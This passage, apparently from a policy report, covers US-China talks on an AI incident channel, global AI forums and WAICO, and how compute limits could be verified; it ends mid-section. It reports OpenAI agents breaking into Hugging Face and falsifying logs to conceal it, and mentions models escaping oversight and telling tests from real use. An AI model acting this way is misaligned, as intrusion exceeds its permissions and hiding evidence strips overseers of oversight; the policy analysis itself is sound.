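The United States proposed the incident channel. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" and presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

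Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official Chinese account listed AI among the subjects but contained no response to the proposal. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue. It seems to have been the first under Trump, but the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier.

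Trade and finance officials attended the talks. Unlike the Geneva delegations, they have their ministers' attention and meet often. But neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier runs an office that could tell whether an AI agent has broken into a server.

### The two texts of September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

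| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

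The sentences are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. This makes the channel a firmer commitment than anything either leader said about AI during the visit. Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and that all parties could discuss the matter further as the technology developed. The Chinese text continued to use "AI".

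This politely leaves the disagreement unresolved, which could affect what gets reported. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but an ordinary agent could shut down a power station. Under Trump's usage that would be an SI incident, but a lawyer looking for a reason not to report it could argue that the agent was not superintelligent. The two governments can avoid the problem by defining the incidents they mean to cover and letting each side keep its own word for the technology.

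The Chinese and U.S. armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This arrangement is separate from the AI channel, though a serious AI incident could easily require both.

The leaders differed more in their public remarks than in their texts. The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026) that Xi urged keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

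### Shenzhen, 19 November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation* (2026). He still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish.

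Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention the military when discussing AI.

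The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this pledge.

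Bessent's two versions differ a good deal. If a general approves an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, the second version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first may not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the governments would have to settle which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

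Even a clear rule might not slow a commander down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Under wartime pressure, officers on any side could end up approving whatever the AI recommends. Liao supports clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, but says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower than the Shenzhen pledge, but both governments put it in writing and it is clear which decision it concerns.

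At a press conference on 20 November, Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The statement was still a change of tone, since he had spent the autumn rejecting guardrails at home.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Before the summit, VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, reported that officials would hold it during or around the Shenzhen gathering. Accounts of the summit describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session on testing models. If that conversation was the exchange, both governments can say they kept their promise, but the presidents had an hour to cover Taiwan, trade, Iran and AI, so they are unlikely to have compared testing methods.

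Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January, so they will have to divide their time between trade and AI there too.

### If the agents had attacked a Chinese company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what an incident channel would have to handle. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

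Hugging Face is an American company. Suppose instead that the agents had broken into ModelScope, the platform where Alibaba hosts models for Chinese developers.

The victim would probably have detected the attack first. OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended, so a channel used only for warnings from the country where an accident began would have carried no warning during the attack. Beijing would have had to use the channel to ask Washington about it. Both countries already have computer emergency response teams, but these teams cannot reliably tell whether an intruder is an AI agent or whose agent it is. ModelScope's staff would presumably have seen traffic from American servers and altered logs. In 2025 Chinese authorities accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the Asian Winter Games in Harbin and the country's national time service,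 and they might well have suspected the agency again.

The news then has to reach the two governments. Chinese rules would have required ModelScope to tell its regulator within a few hours. OpenAI had no similar duty to any federal agency, and California's reporting law may not have covered the attack. So Washington could have heard about the attack from Beijing before hearing from OpenAI. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

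Whether Beijing should then have contacted Washington depends on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The attack on ModelScope would have met that test as soon as the agents got in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. The ModelScope attack would probably not have met that standard unless the agents had tampered with models that other companies download. Bessent's standard, a national security event, lets each government decide what qualifies, and a government responsible for an embarrassing accident would have a reason to judge it minor.

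The two countries could set two thresholds, so that technical staff would routinely ask each other about any suspicious agent and only the gravest cases would go to the leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, gives the example of an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Beijing could keep the first message short, saying when the intrusion began, which addresses it came from, what it had reached and whether it was continuing, and asking Washington to find the source. But the September texts name no office to send or receive it. Triolo expects technical staff to do this work, perhaps within existing safety institutions. CAISI could do it on the American side. In China, the computer emergency team looks better suited than CnAISDA, which is mainly a network of experts.

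Washington's first reply should only confirm that someone has read the message. A useful second reply would have been harder, because if Beijing had asked on 13 July, no American official could have named OpenAI with any confidence. OpenAI itself didn't know yet. But officials could have sent the list of addresses to the main AI companies and cloud providers and asked each to check its own systems, which might well have saved several days. They would also have needed someone with the authority to make a company stop its agents. No general federal law gives officials that authority, though a company in OpenAI's position would be foolish to refuse a request to stop.

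Beijing would then have had to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had ordered the hacking would also blame a private company's failed test. The Americans could have made their explanation more credible by predicting something the Chinese could observe, such as the minute when the remaining traffic would stop. A correct prediction would have proved that the Americans controlled the agents, but not that the attack was an accident. To prove that, OpenAI would have had to show logs from the test, which it might not have wanted a Chinese agency to read.

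Both sides would risk exposing secrets through the channel. Logs can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, how its developer monitors it and which software flaws it exploited. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the government within two days, and Western researchers have concluded that these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, so American officials would hesitate to describe a flaw that American companies had not yet fixed. Beijing would not want to tell Washington which of its networks the agents had entered. The two governments could limit routine messages to times, addresses and effects, and leave out methods. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

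The channel would matter even more if a Chinese laboratory's agents attacked an American company. OpenAI and METR published long reports on the July attack, so Beijing could read most of the facts without asking. A Chinese company would be much less free to publish such a report, so the channel might be Washington's only source.

### What older hotlines can teach

Some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. They chose text because people misunderstand each other less in writing than through interpreters on a telephone. Operators tested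 the line every hour to confirm that somebody was at the other end, and the Americans used passages of Shakespeare and Mark Twain as test messages.

The engineers encrypted the messages with one-time tapes, strips of random characters that each side delivered to the other through its embassy. The method was secure and already well known, so neither country had to reveal its own codes.

The line proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could see what the planes did next. An AI channel should carry messages like this, which explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusions and which the other side can partly check.

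The 1963 memorandum set up a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union but did not require either government to use it. They added a duty to report in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the 1963 memorandum, the September texts on AI provide for a channel, but neither government has promised to report anything through it.

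China and the United States agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1997 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2015 Obama and Xi added a hotline for disputes over cybercrime, which is the closest precedent for the AI channel.

Beijing has repeatedly failed to answer Washington during crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach a senior Chinese official by telephone. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that calls on the hotline rang for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his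 American counterpart.

One common explanation is that Chinese officers and diplomats may not speak for their country until the party leadership has settled on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Another is that some Chinese strategists dislike crisis lines on principle, because they think the lines make American forces bolder near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage someone to drive faster.

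The second explanation applies less to AI accidents, because Beijing gains nothing by keeping Washington uninformed about agents that neither government controls. The first applies fully, which is a reason to run the channel between technical teams that are allowed to exchange facts without waiting for a political decision. The line would also need regular tests, because a Chinese engineer who answers a routine message every morning is more likely to answer an urgent one.

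### A real gain, or talk that suits Beijing

Supporters of the channel make modest claims for it. In CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts said the Washington summit brought no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks such limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes broader cooperation hard. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks and to build some confidence.

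Sceptics reply that Beijing benefits mostly from the talks themselves, which let it present itself as a responsible power and Washington's equal, and give Trump another reason to keep relations friendly. The Straits Times' analysis of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, suggests that Xi's warmth may be his best way to keep the chip dispute from getting worse. In it, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. If Beijing treats dialogue as a favour, it can also withdraw it, as it did with the military talks in 2022.

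Supporters and skeptics of AI talks between the US and China can both cite the 2015 cyber agreement, in which Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security researchers then saw fewer Chinese attacks of this kind. But even with the hotline that the agreement set up, a senior NSA official was saying by late 2018 that China had broken its promise.

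Washington has so far conceded little in exchange for the talks. Greer kept export controls out of them, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If Beijing hoped the talks would get it more chips, it had not succeeded by the end of November. The sceptics have a stronger case when they warn that officials could mistake the channel for protection. A warning system doesn't make any model safer, and a hotline would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking in July. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, is unlikely to be satisfied with a better way of reporting accidents.

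On balance the channel is worth having, though it is still mostly a promise, because it takes little effort and could stop one government from mistaking a company's accident for an attack by the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Officials could also rehearse, starting with the Hugging Face attack. It would make a good first exercise because OpenAI and METR have already published the main facts, so neither government would have to reveal secrets to take part.

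## Summits, United Nations bodies and the Shanghai organisation

Only the United States and China belong to the incident channel, so other governments have to discuss frontier AI in larger forums. These include a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes, two scientific panels and the United Nations. In July 2026 China founded another forum by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

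| Forum | Who belongs | What it can decide | What it has produced on frontier risk | Do China and the US both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | governments, companies and researchers the host invites | voluntary declarations | Bletchley Declaration; company commitments at Seoul | both attend, but both signed only in 2023 and 2026 |
| Network of safety institutes | nine countries and the EU | shared test methods | joint trial tests of models and agents | only the US |
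| International AI Safety Report | experts named by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | its own findings | two full editions | China does; the US did not back the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | its own findings | a mandate for yearly summaries of the evidence | experts from both, but the US voted against it |
| UN General Assembly and Global Dialogue | all 193 UN members | non-binding resolutions; the Dialogue ends in a chairs' summary | general language on safe AI | yes |
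| WAICO | 38 signatories in November 2026 | common standards and joint projects, according to official summaries | nothing yet | only China |

### Four summits, from safety to impact

Britain held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The signatories were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about advanced models that don't do what their makers intend.

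China took no part in the summit's most practical result, an agreement on the second day between ten countries, the EU and leading Western developers that governments should help to test new models before release. Some British politicians had objected to inviting China at all. The first summit therefore included more countries in its discussion of principles than in its plans for testing, and later arrangements have mostly kept that division.

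South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusion goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also signed a statement on severe risks, and hoped to work out risk thresholds before the next summit. In the statement's examples, a model might cross a threshold by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or by escaping human oversight through deceiving people or copying itself. Chinese officials attended but did not sign.

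France named its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that barely addressed frontier risk and set no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

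The fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including both the United States and China for the first time since Bletchley. Most of the declaration concerned access to computing power, skills and economic growth. On safety, it offered a collection of tools and tests that any country could choose to use. Michael Kratsios of the White House said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still sign the declaration because it did not require the United States to do anything.

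Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The summits have gathered more signatures as their subject has moved away from frontier risk. The subject changed partly because of the choice of hosts, who set the agenda, but also because the membership widened. A government whose hospitals can't afford AI has good reason to discuss access before discussing models that only a few companies can build. The change also suited the US administration that took office in January 2025, which disliked talk of catastrophe. It did the most harm to the thresholds from the Seoul summit, which governments never finished.

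The summits' by-products have been their most durable results and have done more than the declarations. Bletchley led to a scientific report, Seoul led to a network of testing institutes, and the promises companies made at Seoul spread the use of frontier safety policies.

### The testing network

The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration also agreed to connect their safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

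The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results, but the network cannot approve or forbid a model. For the San Francisco meeting they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and later exercises covered more languages and then agents. Members also try to find out how much a score depends on the testers' choices. Two rival governments that had not agreed on those choices in advance could get different results from the same model and accuse each other of bias.

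In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had dropped "safety" from its own. The new name fairly describes what the network does. It may also make Chinese participation easier to imagine, because governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

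China had no counterpart to send to San Francisco. CnAISDA, the association of experts it launched three months later, could represent China in the network more easily than it could take part in a joint test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory might be the more useful partner because it tests models itself. Either would need Washington's consent, and an American institute that helped a Chinese laboratory improve its model testing would have to justify that help to Congress.

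### Three reports on the science

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The second full edition came out in February 2026. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text. The report contains no policy recommendations.

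China backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to TIME. Without American backing, a Chinese diplomat can't present the report as common ground, which makes its findings less useful in negotiations, though no less accurate. One of those findings, that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, bears directly on any agreement about testing.

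The United Nations has its own AI panel, which the General Assembly decided to create in September 2024 as part of an agreement called the Pact for the Future. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel covers only non-military AI and writes a yearly summary of the evidence, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

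Its 40 members serve for three years, and no country may have more than two. Secretary-General António Guterres said that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The UN's telecommunications agency, its technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Bengio is a member, as are two Americans and two Chinese.

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the list, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia.

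Lauren Lovelace of the American mission told the Assembly that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and that the selection had not been transparent. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN could address the complaint about transparency by publishing how the reviewers ranked the candidates. The complaint about authority makes more sense as a worry about future rules, since the panel may only summarise evidence and has no authority itself. Governments could later base rules on its findings, as they have done with scientific advice on the climate.

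A third report comes from China, though with foreign help. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that grew out of an annual meeting in the town of Wuzhen, has an AI safety programme led by Zeng Yi and Cambridge University's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

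The writing group assessed how well prepared 24 countries are for frontier risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did fairly well at setting up institutions and worse at technical testing, checking whether developers comply and holding them responsible. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The group also found clear gaps in emergency response and joint cross-border exercises. Because it used only public information, a country that keeps its emergency plans secret would look less prepared than it is.

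On extreme risks, the group is more cautious than the Chinese and Western scientists who have called for red lines. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and thinks the conditions that could trigger a loss of control are poorly understood. But where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. A Western developer's safety policy contains much the same requirements. The group also wants countries to make their test results comparable and to respond to incidents together. No existing forum does this for both China and the United States.

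### What the General Assembly can agree on

In 2024 the United States and China still supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among its more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build up their own AI, with the United States among its more than 140 co-sponsors. Both passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses.

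The two General Assembly resolutions reflect their sponsors' interests. The American resolution encourages safeguards and testing throughout an AI system's life and insists on human rights. The Chinese resolution calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, language that Beijing also uses against American export controls. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, but the United States did not relax its export controls and China did not change its censorship. Support for a resolution is therefore weak evidence of what a government would agree to in a treaty, though it shows what wording both sides accept.

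The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member may take part, and companies and researchers can contribute. Under the 2025 resolution, the chairs write a summary at the end, so governments don't negotiate a common text and none can block one. Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to Reuters, as cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Both governments were appealing to countries that want access to AI. In this account, neither proposed a way to keep the most capable models under control.

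The Dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027. Its main advantage over the summits is that no host can leave a country out or change the subject by renaming the event. But a forum of 193 governments is a poor place to settle the details of a test, and the United States has said that the UN should not make rules for AI.

### From Xi's initiative to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He wanted AI to stay under human control and governments to test systems according to their risk. He also said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers. Guterres later called WAICO a "natural development" of this initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

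Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and published a 13-point action plan with it. Xi presented the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November. He hoped members would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). For almost a year, no other country formally announced that it would join.

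On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Twelve are in Asia and ten in Africa. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, the business newspaper Yicai reported.

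The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. The Foreign Ministry pointed out that China was the first country to ratify it, almost four months after the signing. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its diplomats to notify Beijing, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. China is the depositary, which means it keeps the official text and records who has joined.

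It is less clear when the agreement takes effect. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives the date as 26 November 2026, but it lists the same date for the government resolution by which Russia accepted the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia's decision. On 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

### What WAICO's members have agreed to do

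According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

Other official summaries describe WAICO's work more specifically. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists three main functions: aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian summary adds joint research and education, coordinating national strategies, and helping to use AI in industry and medicine. It also describes the UN as the central platform on which WAICO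 relies.

The closest thing to a safety clause is in the Kazakh government's description of WAICO. The legal news site Zakon.kz reported that the government described the aim as narrowing the technology gap and finding common approaches to the governance, standardisation and safe development of AI, exclusively for civilian purposes. That wording leaves out military AI, as the UN's texts do. These summaries mention no duty to test models or report incidents, and no limit on what anyone may build. They also don't describe WAICO's organs or how its members will vote.

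If each member of the Shanghai organisation has one vote and the majority decides, other countries could outvote China. If decisions must be unanimous, China could block anything it dislikes, but so could any other member, including small countries such as Lesotho. Under either rule China would have considerable influence, because it is the host and the only signatory with developers close to the frontier.

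China has separately promised developing countries that it will fund 5,000 AI research projects over the next five years, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi announced this in a speech at the World AI Conference the day after the signing. He also asked how people should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

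### Who stayed out

The 37 countries named in these accounts include no G7 or EU members, nor Australia or South Korea. Several large or influential developing countries are also missing, including India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so WAICO can't yet claim to speak for the developing world.

It is unsurprising that the United States has not joined an organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The US government won't accept even a UN panel of scientists, on the ground that authoritarian states might influence it, and Kratsios has rejected global governance.

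European governments object less to international rules, so their reasons are probably different. The EU already has the AI Act and would gain little by negotiating standards again with countries that have no comparable law. It would also have to sit beside Russia and Belarus while supporting Ukraine in the war. Western governments have also written their own treaty. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the convention that the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, organised the negotiations.

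The Council of Europe's convention is a legally binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while WAICO's founding documents emphasise development and equality between states. Beijing would have trouble signing the convention, and a European parliament might refuse to ratify WAICO's documents. But the convention does little about frontier risk either. It doesn't require governments to apply it to national security, and it lets them choose how to apply it to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

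### Rival blocs, or a gap that needed filling

Many commentators see WAICO as the start of a rival system. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presented the original proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), written a month before the signing, makes a more careful case. It maps the existing institutions and concludes that AI governance is gaining a second centre, with WAICO as the first organisation meant to anchor it. It also warns that WAICO has no record of conduct by which to judge it.

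According to TNW, other analysts see the Shanghai organisation as a body for developing countries that Western arrangements left out. The G7 wrote its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers without them. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which France and Canada proposed and the OECD hosts, includes some developing countries, but most of its members are rich. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had made inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build up their AI, and that it "portrays itself" as the voice of those being left behind. That wording suggests that a government can accept China's help without fully believing this claim.

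Membership is a rough test of the two views. If WAICO were a bloc, its members would have to choose between it and the Western bodies, and several have not done so. Kenya was a founding member of the testing network that began in San Francisco. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened. Most American allies also voted with China to appoint the UN's scientific panel. So far the evidence fits the second view better. Countries with few AI resources of their own are joining any body that offers them something, and China was offering more in 2026.

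They may face a choice later, most likely over technical standards. WAICO's members might adopt a Chinese test for whether an AI system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, while American products have to pass a different one at home. Companies would then find it easier to sell into one market than both, and a Kenyan regulator would have to decide whose certificate to trust. Beijing could avoid most of this by sending WAICO's proposals through the existing international standards bodies, where American and European companies also have a say.

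For frontier risk, the choice between the two views matters less. China is the only signatory with leading developers, so even if WAICO adopted every safety rule that scientists have proposed, the rules would not apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. China can already regulate its own laboratories without WAICO. The organisation could, however, help countries that use Chinese open-weight models. A ministry in Zambia that runs such a model on its own servers has to deal with misuse and weak safeguards by itself. WAICO could give the ministry tests to run and warn it about newly discovered dangers, much as the World Internet Conference's report recommends. This would help the ministry more than another declaration would, and Western institutes could contribute their public tests without joining the organisation.

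## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

None of the forums that discuss frontier AI can check whether a government keeps its promises. This hardly matters for shared principles, but a government that limits its own laboratories will want to know that its rival has done the same. Most proposals for verification start with large training runs, which need tens of thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and products from a few suppliers. All three leave traces outside the laboratory.

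### What a large training run requires

Suppose an agreement forbids any unapproved training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the full speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 10¹⁵ operations a second. If such a chip averages 40% of that speed, because it often waits for data or for other chips, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

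A developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish the run in 100 days. If we also assume that each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 40 MW, as much as 30,000 American homes use. A government that hid only 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish the same run. The table gives the same calculation for smaller runs.

| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
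|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 29 days |

The chips also depend on only a few companies. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, three companies make most of the fast memory, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are the easiest ingredient to count, because electricity has many other uses and an algorithm fits on a memory stick.

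Better algorithms weaken this argument. If researchers cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. By then the 1,000 hidden chips could train it in a month. Faster chips would shorten the time further.

A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips and 4 MW each look like ordinary commercial data centres in satellite images. The total number of chips stays the same, so spreading them out hides the run from satellites more easily than from a count of chips.

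After the main training run, developers now improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts. Most of this work is generating text, which is also what a model does when it serves customers, so the two can be hard to tell apart. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

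A large country can also break an agreement without hiding any chips. If it has declared a million, it can use 29,000 of them for a forbidden training run and tell inspectors that those chips are being used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore have to find out what known chips are being used for, which is much harder than finding the chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that no agreement can permanently prevent people from building AI with a given level of ability. They think verification could cover the newest and most expensive models, giving governments time to learn what these models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Limiting chip production would give governments more time, but at a high cost.

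### A record inside every chip

Shavit's paper set out the first detailed scheme for checking training runs. (The Chinchilla of its title is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.) The scheme works as follows:

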